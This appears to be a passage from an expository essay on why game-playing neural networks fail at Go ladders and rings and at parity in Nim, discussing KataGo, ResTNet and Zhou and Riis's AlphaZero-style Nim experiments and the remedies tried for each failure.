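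Wu tested these channels only together with KataGo's other Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to endgame play. With all of them removed, the program needed about 1.55 times as much computing to reach the same strength in a two-day training run. The inputs are therefore useful but not essential, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the ladder channels.

This solution works because each side in a ladder has essentially one sensible move at a time, so a short program can follow the line to its end. A fight over a ring offers both players many reasonable moves, and no equally quick calculation settles it. KataGo receives one exact measure of safety, a channel marking areas that stay safe even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row. The algorithm behind this channel is correct for rings too, but most groups in the middle of a game, living or dead,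 do not meet such a strict standard, so the channel seldom shows whether a ring is doomed.

### Attention and 1.7 million ladders

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* also tests ResTNet, its hybrid of convolutional and transformer blocks, on ladders. It uses 1,655,000 ladders from a million games between strong human players, and the defender escapes in half of them. The paper compares ResTNet with the ten-block convolutional network trained on the same games.

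Each network's weights stayed fixed while a small added output was trained to predict 1 if the defender would escape and −1 if it would be captured. A prediction counted as correct only if it was above 0.5 for an escape or below −0.5 for a capture. On 166,500 separate ladders, the convolutional network was right 59.15% of the time and the hybrid 80.01%.

An output between the two thresholds counted as wrong, so these accuracies cannot be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The convolutional network may have misclassified many ladders, or it may have encoded some information about them but too little for a confident answer. Either way, the hybrid's fixed layers made the outcome of a ladder much easier to extract. A fifth of the hybrid's answers were still wrong or uncertain, and the researchers did not test it on these ladders with search or in play.

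Scarce data alone does not easily explain the result. The training games contained about 1.7 ladders each on average, and the convolutional network did much worse than the other network trained on the same games. Its 20 convolutional layers could carry information across the whole board, but reading a long ladder would leave few layers for further computation. A deeper convolutional network might narrow the gap.

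Played-out ladders may still be scarce in the training games, because strong players read a ladder in advance and the one who would lose it usually doesn't play it out. Many positions then contain a possible ladder, but few show its result. The network learns the result only indirectly, from the moves players chose and from who won. Counting positions with possible ladders therefore overstates how much a network can learn about them. A better measure would be the number of games in which changing one distant stone would have changed the right move.

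Ladders are far more common than dangerous rings, yet ELF OpenGo had not mastered ladders after 20 million self-play games. This suggests that some failures persist even when the relevant positions are common, because the correct method is harder to learn than a rough one.

### The rule that solves Nim

Nim is a stronger test than ladders because scarcity is easier to control and the correct rule is known. Two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

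To find out who should win, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. Each column of the result is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. This operation is the exclusive-or, written ⊕, and the result is called the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010

Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 2. Because this is not zero, the player to move can win, and the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero. If the opponent then takes the whole heap of five, the player reduces the heap of four to one. The opponent must take one of the two remaining counters, and the player wins by taking the last.

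The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, so any move from a nim-sum of zero makes it nonzero. From any nonzero nim-sum, some move brings it to zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always restores zero takes the last counter.

Each column requires working out whether a count is odd or even, a property called parity. If one bit in a column is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the other bits give no information about the parity. In Go, by contrast, seeing half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

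Nim is important as the model for impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap if the last player to move wins.

### Training a program to play Nim

Zhou and Riis (*Impartial Games*, 2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It had a hidden size of 128 and shared one layer between its policy and value outputs. The input listed every counter as present or removed, with a marker between heaps.

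They checked the network against the exact answer after each stage of training:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Accuracy of the value output | Policy output's top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Above 60% | Smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | Almost random |

The value accuracies are hard to interpret. By the nim-sum rule, only 384 of the 3,840 positions with five heaps are lost for the player to move. A network that always predicted a win would be right in 90% of them, the same as the trained network. With seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right about 94% of the time. Zhou and Riis tested all positions for five heaps and 10,000 random ones for the larger boards, and do not mention balancing wins and losses. If they did not balance them, the value output showed no clear skill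 on any board.

A network could do worse than the constant guess because the positions in its training games differ from random ones. In a well-played game, the winner leaves a nim-sum of zero after every move, so the player to move is losing in about half the positions.

Individual positions give clearer evidence. From the five-heap starting position, the policy output gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of nine. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses, when the winning move is to take seven. The shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 visits and about nine times in 4 million. The search would have returned to the move sooner if the network had rated the resulting position highly on that first visit, so the value output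 must have misjudged the position too.

On the starting board with seven heaps, the policy was nearly uniform and every value was close to zero. The formula gives three winning moves: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis list seven for the heap of nine, apparently by mistake.) After more than 4 million visits, the winning moves in the heaps of eleven and thirteen had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the search, less than the 2% that each of the 49 legal moves would get by chance.

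The program kept improving against its own earlier versions for a while, even though its accuracy fell as the board grew. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, which wins from the usual starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in any position that can arise. A champion may steer games towards positions that it handles well. Superhuman Go programs are close to champions, but the cyclic attack leads them into positions where they are far from expert.

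### Two controls

To find out whether self-play or the network was at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for the policy and one for the value, and trained them on five-heap Nim with the same settings. A table has no inductive bias, because it stores a separate answer for each position. Both tables reached about 80% accuracy. The policy table was right about twice as often as the policy network, so self-play could produce good moves that the network failed to learn. The value table did no better than the value network. A table would also be useless on a board with too many positions to visit them all.

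In a control version of the game, one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the player with more counters generally outlasts the other. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program and its input work, but the new rules remove more than parity. A player can follow the new strategy without comparing heaps, so almost any network should find it easy.

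### Easy to represent, hard to learn

A very small network can compute parity. A recurrent one needs a single stored value h, which starts at zero and changes with each input bit x:

new h = ReLU(h + x) − 2 · ReLU(h + x − 1)

If h and x are both 0, the result is 0. If one of them is 1, the result is 1, and if both are, it is 2 − 2 = 0. After the last bit, h is the parity of the whole string. Nim requires only slightly more memory. A network that reads the heaps in order has to remember the count in the current heap and the nim-sum of the heaps before it, both of which are below 16. An LSTM with 128 units can easily store both numbers, so the failure is unlikely to come from a limit on what the network can represent.

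Training has no such easy route to these weights. Let y be the correct answer, written as 1 or −1, f the network's output and w one of its weights. If the error is (f − y)², the gradient that adjusts w is the average over the inputs of

2 · (f − y) · ∂f/∂w

The correct answer y affects the gradient for a weight w only through the average of y · ∂f/∂w, which measures how strongly the answer correlates with the effect of that weight. For random strings of n bits there are 2ⁿ different parities, one for each subset of the bits. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of a fixed function with all of them add up to at most 1 if the function stays between −1 and 1. The average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ, or about one in 34 million for 25 bits. The gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct, so it barely helps the network find the right one.

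This argument assumes random inputs and a rule that could be any of the parities, and Nim meets neither condition exactly. Positions near the end of a game have few counters, and with two heaps left, the player to move loses if the heaps are equal. A network could learn these cases first and build on them. Zhou and Riis accept that self-play might teach the cases in this order, but point out that its labels are unreliable, because weak players often lose positions they should have won. In related 2023 work, they found that a modest share of wrong labels reduced parity learning to guessing, even on strings of moderate length.

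Changing the architecture may not be enough. Zhou and Riis cite a proof that a standard transformer fails on parity once its input is long enough. They also cite a network with an adjustable number of steps that learned parity almost perfectly but did not generalize to longer strings. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim, but did not test any.

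Parity also affects a much stronger program. Zhou and Riis composed a chess ending in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. The policy output of a large Leela Chess Zero network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value output for the winning move was correct, and the search corrected the choice after a few visits.

### What fixed each failure

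The three failures respond differently to the same remedies:

| | Rings | Ladders | Nim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | Very rare | Common | Parity matters throughout the game |
| Hand-made inputs | Exact liberty counts did not prevent the failure | KataGo receives the answer from an ordinary program | Not tried, but supplying the nim-sum would solve the game |
| Different architecture | Mixed results; a pure transformer remained vulnerable | Attention raised recognition from 59% to 80% | Lookup tables improved the policy on five heaps |
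| More data or larger networks | Corrected the trained rings but not new variants | Improved with training; a larger network may do better | No fix found at seven heaps |

Hand-made inputs work when someone can write a short program that computes the answer. Such programs exist for ladders and Nim, but nobody has one that decides whether an arbitrary ring lives or dies. Zhou and Riis propose a more general version of the same remedy, in which a network learns when to call a separate module for exact calculation. For rings, such a module could at least trace a group and count its eyes correctly, but the network would still have to judge the surrounding fight.

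The Nim experiment is a poor model of Go. The networks were tiny and far from superhuman, and they received little training. If each of the roughly 500 rounds of training used 100 games, as the description suggests, the run had about 50,000 games, compared with 4.2 million in the 19-day KataGo run that Wu describes. A longer run or a different kind of network might learn seven-heap Nim without difficulty. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim.

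The two games also cause different problems in training. No simple rule is even roughly right for parity, so a network gets almost no signal to start from. For rings and ladders, simple rules are right nearly all the time, so training strongly reinforces them despite their exceptions. More varied examples could correct these rules by exposing the exceptions, but they would help much less with parity, where the difficulty is finding any useful rule at all.
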